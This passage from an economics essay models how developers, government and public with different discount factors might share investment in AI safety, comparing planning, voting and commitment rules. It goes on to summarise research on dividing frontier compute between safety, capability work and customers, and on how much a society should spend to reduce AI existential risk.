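The running example has discount factors of 0.80 for the developers, 0.95 for the government and 0.98 for the public, with equal weights. If we also assume α = 0.5, we get the following figures.

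| Actor | Share it would invest alone | 1 / (1 − αδ) | Long-run weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 40.0% | 1.667 | 30.1% |
| Government | 47.5% | 1.905 | 34.4% |
| Public | 49.0% | 1.961 | 35.4% |

The effective discount factor is 0.301 × 0.80 + 0.344 × 0.95 + 0.354 × 0.98 = 0.915, and the investment share is half of that, 45.8%. The evaluation team would therefore spend about five and a half months a year on new tests and training. The developers alone would have chosen 4.8 months and the public 5.9, so the actors' preferences differ by at most about five weeks. Giving the developers half of the weight instead of a third, with a quarter each for the other two, would lower the share to 44.4%. Leaving the developers out would raise it to 48.3%.

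At the settled stock, an addition has to return 1/0.915, or 9.2% a year. This hurdle is slightly lower than the 9.9% for the team's proposal in year 10, because part of an addition to the stock lasts into later years, when the patient actors have more influence. The proposal returned 7%, which is too little for either hurdle. The planner in year 0 knows that the planner in year 10 will refuse the proposal and leaves it out of the plan, so nobody hires staff for it.

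The same algebra gives the commitment plan. Becker (2011) worked it out this way for two actors under the same assumptions in *Optimal Growth with Heterogeneous Agents and the Twisted Turnpike*, and found that the plan needs a different rule for each period. In the example, the share that the year-0 planner schedules for year t is α times an average of the discount factors, with weights proportional to λ_i δ_i^t / (1 − αδ_i). In year 0, δ_i^t equals 1 for everyone, so the plan begins with the same 45.8%, and the developers' weight shrinks after that.

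| Year | Investment share under the commitment plan | Investment share in the time-consistent social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| 1 | 46.1% | 45.8% |
| 5 | 47.1% | 45.8% |
| 10 | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| 20 | 48.4% | 45.8% |
| 50 | 48.7% | 45.8% |
| Limit | 49.0% | 45.8% |

A naive planner who draws up a new commitment plan every year, and believes in it each time, also invests 45.8% every year, because each new plan starts there. The group never invests the 47.9% it promised for year 10. Under these assumptions, time consistency changes the group's forecasts but not its investment. The change matters to anyone who relies on the forecasts, such as a university deciding how many evaluators to train.

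The coincidence is specific to logarithmic utility, where today's best share does not depend on the shares later planners choose. With other utility functions, a planner who expects later planners to invest too little may invest more to compensate, or less because they will use up the extra investment too soon.

### How the spread of patience changes the average

The plain mean of the three discount factors is 0.910, hardly different from the effective factor of 0.915. The gap grows as α rises.

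| α | Developers' weight | Government's weight | Public's weight | Effective discount factor | Investment share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 32% | 34% | 34% | 0.913 | 27.4% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 34% | 35% | 0.915 | 45.8% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 36% | 45% | 0.935 | 84.2% |
| 1.0 | 7% | 27% | 67% | 0.960 | 96.0% |

In the last row the yield is proportional to the stock, so additions never have diminishing returns, and the public's weight is ten times the developers'. This row also best represents a durable stock, because A can include the part of the old stock that survives the year. Much of the safety stock lasts more than a year, which is a reason to take the lower rows seriously, although new generations of models make some of it obsolete sooner.

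Two groups with the same mean factor can also invest quite different shares of the yield. Two actors with factors of 0.70 and 0.98 have a mean of 0.84, as do two actors with factors of 0.83 and 0.85. At α = 0.9, however, the first pair has an effective factor of 0.912 and invests 82% of the yield, while the second has an effective factor of about 0.840 and invests 76%. Because each year's yield feeds the next, this difference compounds until the first pair has 2.3 times the stock of the second.

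Studies of other decisions also find that disagreement about discount rates can make a group act more patiently. In *Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a company pays dividends to shareholders with two different discount rates and can ask them for more capital. In the paper's numerical example, the company's value to its shareholders rises as the two rates move further apart around a fixed average of 80%. Ebert, Wei and Zhou (2020), in *Weighted discounting*, found that groups with more diverse discount rates invest later, which is the patient choice there because investing means giving up the option to wait.

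This effect arises because, in the logarithmic formula, an actor's contribution to the group's valuation of the stock is proportional to 1 / (1 − αδ), which rises increasingly fast as δ approaches 1. Raising one actor's δ from 0.84 to 0.98 therefore adds more to the valuation than lowering another's from 0.84 to 0.70 takes away.

### Who gains from time consistency

Drugeon and Wigniolle compared the two plans for a pair of actors with logarithmic utility, private consumption and a yield proportional to the stock. Under the time-consistent policy, the less patient actor is better off, the more patient one is worse off, and the weighted total of their welfare, judged in year 0, is lower.

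The total has to fall because the commitment plan is by definition the one that maximises it. The shortfall is what the year-0 planner loses by being unable to bind later planners. Those planners weigh the actors afresh, so they would not see abandoning the plan as a loss in the same way.

The size of the gains and losses follows from a simple pattern. Both plans give each actor the same consumption in year 0. After that, actor i's consumption grows in proportion to δ̄ under the time-consistent policy and in proportion to δ_i under the commitment plan. By year t, the first is (δ̄/δ_i)^t times the second. Over the actor's whole future the difference in welfare adds up to

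[δ_i / (1 − δ_i)²] × ln(δ̄ / δ_i)

which is positive for anyone less patient than the effective factor and negative for anyone more patient.

The same algebra covers three actors. In the running example with a proportional yield, δ̄ is 0.96. In year 10 the developers consume 6.2 times what they would under the commitment plan and the government 11% more, while the public consumes 19% less. The government gains because its discount factor of 0.95 is just below the average. Over their whole futures, the change is as good for the developers as doubling their consumption in every year, and as bad for the public as losing 64% of its consumption in every year. But the public's position under the commitment plan was exceptional, because it would eventually have owned nearly everything.

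The choice between the two plans matters much less when the benefit is common to all and returns diminish. The plans then differ only in how fast the stock grows. At α = 0.5, the developers gain the equivalent of about 0.4% more benefit every year, the public loses about 0.4%, and the government loses less than 0.1%. The government now loses rather than gains because it would invest 47.5% on its own, and the commitment plan stays closer to that figure for most of the years that matter to it.

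A binding treaty would therefore add little in this version of the example. In the long run it would make the safety stock 15% larger but raise the yearly benefit by only 0.7%, because most of the extra yield would go into maintaining the larger stock. At α = 0.9, the treaty would make the stock about 60% larger and the yearly benefit 14% higher. The value of a binding treaty to the group depends heavily on how quickly the returns to safety work diminish.

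### Limits of the model

The general version of the theory assumes that a settled stock exists and then describes it. In their 2017 paper, Drugeon and Wigniolle could calculate the value functions in the logarithmic case but had no general proof that they exist. The solution also may not be unique. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) analyses successive governments whose discounting mixes two constant rates. It finds many sets of rules that no government wants to depart from, and these lead to a continuous range of possible long-run stocks. This happens because each planner's best choice depends on what later planners will do, so different expectations can be self-fulfilling.

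Of the possible solutions, the logarithmic one is the only one a group would reach by reasoning backwards from a distant end. Suppose the problem ends after a fixed number of years. The last planner consumes everything, the one before has a single best reply to that, and so on back to the start. As the final year moves further away, the first planner's investment share approaches α·δ̄, the share in the logarithmic solution.

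The model also omits uncertainty and catastrophe, which is a larger gap for AI safety. Adding a constant 2% annual chance of a catastrophe that ends all benefits would lower the investment share in the example from 45.8% to 44.8%. But this calculation treats the risk as fixed, when the purpose of the investment is to reduce it.

A later paper, *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (Cao, Guan and colleagues, 2026), studies a related decision under uncertainty. A company's reserves fluctuate at random, and it fails if they run out. Its shareholders differ in patience, and its managers must decide how large a reserve to hold before paying dividends. This resembles a safety team deciding how much capacity to build before it spends time on routine clearances. If the planner uses a plain weighted sum, as in the model above, and the reserves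 have constant average growth and volatility, exactly one time-consistent policy has the simple form "pay out everything above this level". In the paper's numerical examples, the level rises with the proportion of patient shareholders.

That simple answer depends on how the planner combines the shareholders' interests. Cao and colleagues also consider planners who give extra weight to the shareholders with the lowest expected payoffs, the impatient ones. For some common ways of doing this, including adding up the logarithms of the payoffs, no policy of that form is time-consistent.

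Deng, Yu and Zhang (2023), in *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates*, ask when a group should make a single irreversible move, such as closing an investment whose value fluctuates. Here too there are usually many time-consistent policies. If the planner uses a plain weighted sum and the investment meets suitable conditions, one of these policies is at least as good as all the others from every starting point. They also construct a case in which the planner ignores any payoff above a cap and no such policy exists, so the planner's preferred policy depends on the investment's current value. The decision to stop a programme for good may therefore be harder to settle in advance than the yearly budget.

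The actors in the example are individually consistent, but the 2017 formula also allows for actors who put an extra discount on everything after the current year. If all three valued the entire future at 80% of what their usual discount factors imply, the investment share would fall from 45.8% to 40.3%, which is nearly the share the developers would choose alone without the extra discount.

Finally, the rules cannot depend on history. Later planners look only at the stock, so a planner who cuts the investment share faces no consequences beyond a smaller stock. *Optimal macroprudential policy with preemptive bailouts* (2025), a study of bank regulation that uses the same kind of rule, notes that such rules are generally inferior to ones that depend on past conduct.

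In the running example, suppose all planners invested 48.1% of the yield every year instead of 45.8%. At α = 0.5, every planner would prefer this constant share to any other for their own year and all later ones. Each planner would be tempted to cut the share to 45.8% for one year and leave the higher investment to the others. But if a single cut led all later planners to settle for 45.8% too, the planner who made it would lose more than they gained. The higher share could then survive without a binding treaty if everyone remembered past conduct and expected a breach to have this effect.

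The gain is small, equivalent to about 0.2% of the yearly benefit, and the threat that supports it may not be credible. After a breach, the remaining planners would all do better to forgive it and return to 48.1%, so a planner who expected forgiveness would have no reason to avoid a breach. Each planner would choose 45.8% without any threat. That figure is better understood as what the group can rely on when promises have no effect than as the most it could achieve.

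## Other rules for reaching one consistent policy

In the running example, the group invests 45.8% of the yearly yield under the time-consistent social optimum, although every planner would prefer a constant 48.1%. Other rules can also produce a single lasting policy, but each gives up equal treatment of dates, respect for what everyone alive wants, or a say for every actor.

### Weights that shift towards the patient

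A planner who lets the weights drift towards the patient actors, in proportion to their discount factors, never has to reverse a decision. Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, shows that nobody has to impose these weights from outside. They arise when people with different discount factors pool their capital and share consumption efficiently. Each year the planner updates them as follows:

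new weight = old weight × actor's discount factor / weighted mean of all discount factors

After one year, the developers' weight falls from a third to 29.3%, while the government's rises to 34.8% and the public's to 35.9%. Investment follows the commitment plan.

It is hard to explain why later planners should accept these weights. Millner and Heal (2015), in *Collective intertemporal choice*, point out that the weights depend on the time since a fixed starting date. The planner behaves as if people still benefited today from what they consumed in the past. Whether that is reasonable depends on who those people are, and Millner and Heal give two examples.

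In one example, twin sisters each inherit half of a fortune at age 60. By 70, the impatient twin has spent most of her half. A planner who then gives the sisters equal weight again would transfer some of the patient twin's savings to her sister. Most people would find that unfair, which favours consistency.

In the other example, a country finds enough oil to pay for public goods for generations. Half of each generation cares a lot about its descendants and half cares little. With shifting weights, the half that cares little soon has no influence, because of a starting date that nobody alive chose. Millner and Heal think using the same rule in every generation is more attractive here, even if it means giving up consistency.

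A five-year agreement between named AI companies resembles the inheritance, because the same companies enjoy the early benefits and bear the later costs. It is therefore fair to hold them to the original terms. A safety institution meant to last fifty years is more like the oil fund.

In *Temptation and self-control for the impure benevolent planner*, Hayashi, Kiguchi and Takeoka (2023) doubt that planners can keep to such a schedule once the less patient, who may be a majority, object to it. They also cite an earlier argument by Hayashi that a past decision is not in itself a reason to continue with it. If a planner had a good reason to weigh everyone equally in year 0, the same reason should apply in year 1.

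### Giving future generations their own weight

The planners discussed so far consider only the preferences of people alive at the time of the decision. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, add the preferences of later generations. In their model, each generation lives for one period, cares about its descendants' consumption and passes on its discount factors. The planner must agree with a preference only if everyone in the present and all future generations shares it. This weaker requirement lets the planner use one constant discount factor and still give every person in every generation some weight.

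The constant factor must be high enough, and the exact condition depends on the horizon and on people's tastes:

- If the horizon is finite and all actors value a year's benefits in the same way, the planner's factor must be higher than that of the least patient actor, which is 0.80 in the running example.
- If the horizon is finite and the actors' ways of valuing benefits are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others, it must be higher than that of the most patient actor, here 0.98.
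- If the horizon is infinite, the threshold is the most patient actor's factor even when everyone values benefits in the same way.

Comparing two years explains the finite cases. Suppose the weights on the people alive today sum to 1. The planner then values a unit of benefit next year at the weighted average of their discount factors, plus any weight given directly to next year's people. This sum is the planner's discount factor, and it must exceed the lowest individual factor. If the actors value different things, the calculation must hold for each actor separately, so the planner's factor must exceed every individual factor.

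With an infinite horizon, a less patient planner would have to exclude the present public. A planner with a discount factor of 0.95 values a unit in year 150 at 0.95^150, and the present public's share of that value cannot exceed the total. This limits the present public's weight to 0.9% of all the weight on people alive today, and the limit falls towards zero as the horizon lengthens.

The higher threshold fits AI safety better because developers and the public are unlikely to value a year's results in the same way. Developers care about how quickly they can release a model, while the public cares more about accidents. Under this threshold, the planner would need a factor above 0.98. With α = 0.5 and a long horizon, the group would invest between 49% and 50% of the yield.

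Such a planner can approve an investment that everyone alive opposes. Suppose it costs 1 unit today and returns 1.015 units in a year. Even the public values that return at only 0.995 today, so all three actors oppose the investment. A planner with a factor of 0.99 values it at 1.005 and approves it. Next year's people would agree, since they receive the benefit without paying for it. Hayashi and colleagues describe this extra patience as a kind of paternalism.

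The choice of factor also determines how much future generations count, and the condition on the discount factor does not settle that choice. In the simplest case, with only the public, a factor of 0.99 gives next year's generation 1% of the weight of today's, and each later one slightly less. Together, all future generations then count as much as the present one. With a factor of 0.995, they count three times as much as the present one.

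Hayashi and colleagues also describe milder ways to relax the unanimity requirement. Billot and Qu apply the requirement only to a limited class of trades between two dates, which lets the planner average the actors' discount factors. In the running example the average is 0.91, so the group would invest 45.5%. In Hayashi and Lombardi's approach, the planner values each person's benefits using everyone's discount factors. The planner must still adopt one person's factor, but can choose it fairly with a version of the median.

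### Judging by the least satisfied actor

A planner can also judge a programme by the actor who likes it least. Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *On Multiple Discount Rates*, derive this maxmin rule from a set of fairness conditions. Each actor's score for a stream of benefits x_0, x_1, x_2 and so on is

(1 − δ) × (x_0 + δx_1 + δ²x_2 + …)

and the group's score is the lowest of these. Multiplying by 1 − δ turns the total into an equivalent steady flow, so that patient actors do not get higher scores simply because they count more of the future.

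If benefits are steady, all actors have the same score and each can veto any change. The evaluation team's proposal to give up 1 unit in year 10 for 1.07 in year 11 fails in both year 0 and year 10, because the developers would lose from it and can veto it.

The rule has a stronger effect when the group is still building up its stock. Benefits then start low and rise later, and the developers have the lowest score because they put the most weight on the early years. The planner's best choice is therefore the developers' preferred plan, which is to invest 40%. If the group instead started with an unusually large stock and ran it down, the public would have the lowest score, and the share would be 49%. AI safety is a young field whose stock is still small, so in practice this rule would favour the developers.

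It does not always prevent reversals either. Suppose everyone receives 3 units in year 0. From year 1, they can have either 1 unit every year, or nothing in year 1 and 1.05 units every year after that. In year 0, the public has the lowest score under both options and prefers to wait, so the planner chooses the delayed benefits. In year 1, the 3 units are in the past. The developers' score for waiting is now 0.84, compared with 1 for the steady benefits, so the planner switches to the steady benefits.

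Chambers and Echenique also derive a compromise between the maxmin rule and adding up welfare. The planner considers several ways of weighting the discount factors and judges each programme by the least favourable one. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How to choose a discount rate for long term public policies*, the choice between adding up and maxmin depends on how strong a notion of fairness between generations one accepts. In the running example, however, the maxmin rule protects the least patient of the living and leaves later generations with less.

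### Voting on whole plans

The actors could also vote instead of relying on a planner. If they can vote on any plan, the impatient and patient actors can together outvote the actor with the middle discount factor, even though they disagree with each other.

Pakhnin demonstrates this with three actors and three periods. Applying his argument to the running example, with each period lasting a decade, gives discount factors per decade of 0.107 for the developers, 0.599 for the government and 0.817 for the public. The actors share 100 units of benefit that do not grow, and they value each decade's benefit by its logarithm.

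The government's best plan is to use 51.1 units in the first decade, 30.6 in the second and 18.3 in the third. Someone proposes taking 3 units from the second decade and adding 1 to the first and 2 to the third. The developers like the extra unit at the start and care little about the rest. The public likes the extra units at the end. Both vote for the change and outvote the government.

The new plan isn't safe either, as the following sequence of votes shows.

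| Plan | First decade | Second decade | Third decade | Who prefers it to the plan in the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government's best plan | 51.1 | 30.6 | 18.3 | |
| First amendment | 52.1 | 27.6 | 20.3 | Developers and public |
| Second amendment | 50.1 | 29.6 | 20.3 | Government and public |
| Third amendment | 50.1 | 31.6 | 18.3 | Developers and government |
| Government's best plan again | 51.1 | 30.6 | 18.3 | Developers and government |

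After four votes the group is back where it started. No plan can end the cycle, because for every plan there is another that a majority prefers. If a plan differs from the government's best one, the government must want to change the balance between some two neighbouring decades, and at least one other actor wants to change it in the same direction. The government's best plan loses to one that the other two actors both prefer.

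### Restricting the vote

Pakhnin describes a rule that Beck proposed in 1978, in which each actor nominates the plan it likes best and the group votes only on those plans. The government's plan wins both of its votes. The public prefers it to the developers' plan, which uses 89 of the 100 units in the first decade, and the developers prefer it to the public's plan, which uses only 40. But the rule works only because the first amendment, which two of the three actors would prefer to the government's plan, is not on the ballot.

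A vote in every period has the same outcome without fixing the whole plan in advance, but it matters what the actors vote on. If they take the amounts for later decades as given, the budget leaves only one possible amount for the current decade, so there is nothing to decide. In *On discounting and voting in a simple growth model*, Borissov, Pakhnin and Puppe (2017) have people vote on the rate of consumption instead, so each voter can choose between using more now and leaving more for later. The median voter's preferred rate wins.

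For the evaluation team, this means voting each year on the investment share. A majority supports raising any share below the government's preferred 47.5% and lowering any share above it. If the actors vote according to their true preferences, the government's share wins every year and the policy is time-consistent. The government is a "dictator" in Jackson and Yariv's technical sense, but only because its preferred share is the median.

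Voting can do better than the planner by the planner's own standard. The vote produces a share close to the 48.1% that planners with equal weights would prefer but cannot rely on. It gives the group about 94% of the welfare gain from moving from 45.8% to 48.1%. Millner and Heal suggest that a planner may find it easier to hand the decision permanently to voters than to a more patient planner, because voters are more likely to accept a procedure that gives them power.

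They also tested the idea on the pure rates of time preference that economists recommended in the survey by Drupp and colleagues. Their planner gave more weight to people with higher discount rates, to make up for the lower welfare totals that such rates produce. This planner discounted at 1.15% a year, while the median voter's rate was 0.53%. The best rate by the planner's standard was close to zero, and compared with that rate, planning lost about twice as much welfare as voting.

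Voting's advantage depends on which actor is the median. Suppose a minister who expects to leave office soon has a discount factor of 0.74. The developers, with 0.80, are now the median, and the vote reduces investment to 40%. The time-consistent social optimum falls only to 42.5%, so planning is now better by the planner's standard. Voting also doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so the public's vote would count for no more if the public became even more patient.

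Real groups may be more patient than their median member. Pakhnin reports an experiment in which groups of five decided by majority vote. People made the patient choice 42% of the time when they decided alone and 81% of the time in groups. In two other experiments that required unanimity, groups were also more patient than individuals. The participants could exchange information and had to coordinate, so they may not have voted according to their private preferences.

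### Policies that count elapsed time

In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) ask how an AI agent should act for several people who discount the future differently. Their example is a hotel with two owners, Alice and Bob, who each earn $3 million a year. They can expand it once. That year, each pays $1 million and earns nothing, and after that each earns $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table gives the present value of each choice in millions of dollars.

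| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The best total comes from waiting two years and then expanding. An agent that looks only at the current state of the hotel cannot do this, because the hotel is the same in each of those years. It has to expand at once, never expand, or decide at random. If it expands with probability one quarter each year, the expected total is 13.67. An agent that also counts the years can reach 14.11.

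Bahmani and colleagues prove that such counting is always enough. The best policy depends only on the current state and the time elapsed, and after some number of steps the agent can do what the most patient person wants. This can take many steps if the discount factors are very close together. In one case they constructed, with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, it takes 762. They also show that the best policy is quick to compute unless the factors are extremely close, while finding the best rule that ignores elapsed time is computationally hard.

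The agent must never restart its count. If Alice and Bob add up their interests again after two years, they will again conclude that they should wait two more years, and they will never expand. The policy is therefore a commitment plan that a machine can follow. For the evaluation team, the agent would follow that plan's yearly schedule of investment shares. A software agent may keep to the schedule more reliably than a committee, but only as long as its owners do not change its instructions.

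### Which rule suits a body that answers to people not yet born

The table compares the rules in the running example, with α = 0.5. The settled stock is the long-run level of the shared safety stock, compared with the time-consistent social optimum.

| Rule | Investment share | Settled stock | What the group gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers alone | 40.0% | −24% | The other actors' say |
| Least satisfied actor, starting from a small stock | 40.0% | −24% | The patient actors' influence while the stock grows |
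| Average discount factor | 45.5% | −1% | Some programmes that everyone wants |
| Time-consistent social optimum | 45.8% | 0% | The higher share that every planner would prefer |
| Yearly vote (median actor) | 47.5% | +8% | Attention to how strongly actors feel |
| Commitment plan, shifting weights or elapsed time | 45.8%, rising to 49.0% | +15% | Equal treatment of dates |
| Feng and Ke, factor above 0.98 | 49.0% to 50.0% | +15% to +19% | The right of the living to refuse unanimously |

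These differences are modest because returns diminish quickly at α = 0.5. At α = 0.9, the stock would be 79% smaller than the time-consistent social optimum under the developers' plan and 60% to 96% larger than that optimum under Feng and Ke's rule.

Some governments and international organisations may want a safety body that answers to future generations as well as to its present members. Shifting weights would give such a body a large stock, but only because one founding actor, the public, happens to be patient. Without the public, the share would never rise above the government's 47.5%. A vote has a similar weakness, since only the living take part. Pakhnin warns that the median voter's discount rate is usually much higher than the most patient person's, so a vote may neglect future generations.

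Feng and Ke's rule is the best fit because it alone gives the unborn weight of their own. Its main drawback is that it can overrule everyone alive, but this would happen less often than it might seem. For projects with a cost now and a single return a year later, a body with a discount factor of 0.99 would approve any return above 1.0%. The public would require more than 2.0%, and the government more than 5.3%. The body would therefore overrule everyone alive only on projects returning between 1.0% and 2.0%. Between 2.0% and 5.3%, the public would agree with it, but it would lose a vote among the three actors, so it would need a budget that the government and the developers cannot cut.

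## Dividing compute between safety, capability research and customers

The investment shares in the running example only describe how to divide safety work between immediate use and lasting improvements. Suppose a developer gives 5% of its compute to safety and reinvests 45.8% of that, the share in the time-consistent social optimum. It then uses about 2.3% of its total compute for new tests and methods and 2.7% for checking current models. How much compute to give to safety is a separate decision that depends on what else the compute could do.

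The main alternatives to safety research are capability research, which makes models more powerful, and serving customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models how a regulator should divide one company's compute among the three. The model extends Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which examines when a regulator can guarantee limits on both monthly risk and delay.

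### How the three uses interact

Gan's scenario starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the company's total compute doubles every six months. Capability research gets 50% of the compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%.

Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at the following pace:

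pace = φ(F) × √(research share × total compute)

Here φ(F) is the productivity of research, which grows tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. Because of the square root, halving the research share slows progress by 29%. Since compute keeps growing, this delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months.

Safety research builds up knowledge, S:

monthly increase in S = 0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)]

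The first half in the brackets represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a company learns from watching its models in use. Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

This knowledge lowers the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The catastrophe in this model is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

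hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace) × e^(−S)

State risk builds up every month that a model of a given capability is in use. Step risk comes from training a more capable one. Raising S by 0.69 halves both from then on. Slower capability research prolongs exposure to state risk but also gives safety knowledge more time to grow before the dangerous models arrive. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole period. At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75%.

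The value of customer services rises with the square root of the compute customers receive, and better models raise it further. The regulator minimises the probability of catastrophe within two limits. The first is a service budget, which caps how much service customers lose. In the main case, the cap is 11.5% of the services they would otherwise get during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth. The second is a deadline, which allows each capability milestone to arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival might otherwise overtake the company.

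The inputs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the year that a rival would need to catch up from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that offered its risk figures as an example. Gan assumed the 50/5/45 split and the tenfold gains, and set the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability from 75% to 40%. The results follow from these judgements, and Gan also repeated the analysis with a full-speed probability of 25%.

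### Who should give up the compute

Extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability research. If it comes from customers, every capability still arrives on time. A budget of 11.5% leaves customers with (1 − 0.115)² × 45% = 35.2% of the compute, which raises the safety share to 14.8%. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their share, but better models arrive later and the takeoff period ends later.

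When capability research stops at the end, its half of the compute becomes free. If customers can use all of it, their share rises from 45% to 95%, so they lose a lot of services for every month that the end is delayed. They lose much less if the freed machines are unsuitable for serving them, because their share then stays at 45%. The table compares the two sources for one more percentage point of safety compute, starting from the 14.8% allocation. Gan measures services in index units, and customers would receive 31.3 units during the takeoff period at full speed.

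| | Customers pay | Research pays, customers can use the freed compute | Research pays, customers cannot use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services lost | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Reduction in H | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Reduction in H per unit of services lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

Taking compute for safety from capability research reduces the hazard 25% more than taking it from customers, because knowledge gets extra time to accumulate. Research is still the worse source if finishing brings customers a large gain. The two sources are equally good when customers get 63.5% of the compute after the takeoff period. Above that share, the compute for safety should come from customers, and below it, some should come from capability research too.

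The threshold rises when the regulator allows customers to lose more, because each additional unit of compute taken from them does more harm than the last. Once the service budget exceeds 30.2%, capability research is the better source of compute even if customers could use everything it frees. The threshold also rises if customers value extra compute less steeply. Replacing the square root with a fourth root raises it to 240%, so the compute should come from research in every case. Gan notes that short-run estimates of demand for AI services point in this direction.

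The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64% of the compute, because trimming a large research budget causes little delay. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent at least 73% of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on something other than paying customers, according to the stock-market filing that Gan cites. If all of that went to capability research, the compute for safety should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64%.

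### Why safety compute should come early

A constant safety share of 14.8%, with the extra compute taken from customers, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Varying the share over time lowers it further for the same loss to customers. Gan's best two-stage plan gives safety 25.8% of the compute until capability reaches 0.3, after about twelve months, and then returns it to 5%. Customers give up almost half their compute in the first stage and get it back in the second. This plan lowers the probability to 52.1%, and a twelve-stage plan lowers it to 51.0%.

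If the full-speed probability is 25%, the twelve-stage plan lowers it to 13.8%. In both cases the plan cuts H by 49%. Also allowing cuts to capability research would improve the result by less than one percentage point at this budget.

Knowledge from safety work protects against the hazard of all later months, so it is most useful when gained in the first month and almost useless when gained in the last. Giving compute to safety early also takes less from customers, because the company has fewer machines then and its models are worse. A 10% share of compute is four times as many machines in month 12 as at the start.

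The second advantage depends on an assumption that favours starting early. In Gan's model, a 10% safety share produces as much knowledge in month 1 as in month 12, even though that share is four times as much compute by then. If learning grew with the square root of compute, the growth in compute would no longer favour early work. Early work also loses some of its advantage if new models make old safety knowledge obsolete. Gan's main case leaves out this obsolescence, but the running example includes it in the shared safety stock.

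The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If state risk continued at its final level and faded only as knowledge grew, a constant safety share of 14.5% would still leave a 99% probability of catastrophe. The 51% figure excludes the risk from rivals, who in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) can undo much of the gain by continuing to race.

The regulator can choose a constant split in advance without knowing exactly how safety research works. Gan tested 13 versions of the technology. In the ten where safety work does not speed up capability research, a split chosen in advance comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice with full knowledge, at the 11.5% budget. In the other three, the gap can reach 5.9 points. A body that wants to commit to a safety share early should therefore first find out how much of the safety work also makes models more capable.

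### Where time preference enters

Gan discounts customer services at 3% a year but does not discount the hazard. The running example's discount factors can replace that rate to show what impatience would change. Gan proves that safety's share should fall relative to customers' share if compute grows at least twice as fast as the discount rate and the productivity of safety research stays constant. With compute doubling every six months, the growth condition holds for anyone who values a benefit a year away at more than half its present value, so the developers, with a factor of 0.80, easily meet it. The result holds under the same conditions if the actor also discounts the harm from a catastrophe.

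Impatience therefore has more effect on how much safety work an actor will accept than on when it should happen. Customers lose services from the first month, but the benefit of protection comes mainly at the end. At full speed, capability reaches the halfway point only after 15 months, and three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. The developers discount a benefit at month 16.5 to 74% of its size, the government to 93% and the public to 97%. In Gan's model, these differences would appear in the service budget, which the regulator sets before the calculation begins.

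Starting early may also make a plan easier to keep. The evaluation team's commitment plan requires a larger investment share in later years than later planners would choose. The two-stage compute plan requires its biggest sacrifice in the first year, so later planners have fewer difficult commitments to keep. Its weak point is the start, when impatient actors have to accept that sacrifice all at once.

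The actors differ more in how much they think a catastrophe would destroy. Suppose everyone receives a benefit of 1 unit a year for ever. The developers value that future at 5 units, the government at 20 and the public at 50. The developers and the public can therefore agree on the probability and date of a catastrophe and still disagree tenfold about the value of preventing it.

### How much a society should spend

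Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, argues that people should pay a lot for safety even if they care only about themselves. Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction. In the model, a typical person gives up part of their income every year until the danger arrives, typically ten years from now. The best share of income, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = responsiveness of the risk to spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life

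US agencies value a life at about $10 million, around 180 times an average American's yearly consumption. Jones first assumes a 1% risk and a responsiveness of 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending reduces the risk by 0.01% of its size. This gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of GDP.

A fuller version assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The recommended share is then 15.8% of GDP a year. Over 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average recommended share is 8.1%, but the best amount is zero in a third of them, mostly those in which the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it.

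These figures are too high for the assumptions behind them, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. The calculation compares the gain from ten years of spending with the cost of only one year. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP. That spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, and Jones values the life at stake as worth roughly 120 years' consumption after allowing for the ten-year wait. The gain is therefore worth about 0.4 years' GDP.

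Counting all ten years of spending lowers the quick estimate from 1.8% to 0.18%. In the fuller version, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%, so the best amount is zero at the 1% risk that Jones used to be cautious. The best share is 8.3% of GDP a year at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Heavy spending is therefore still justified if the researchers are about right.

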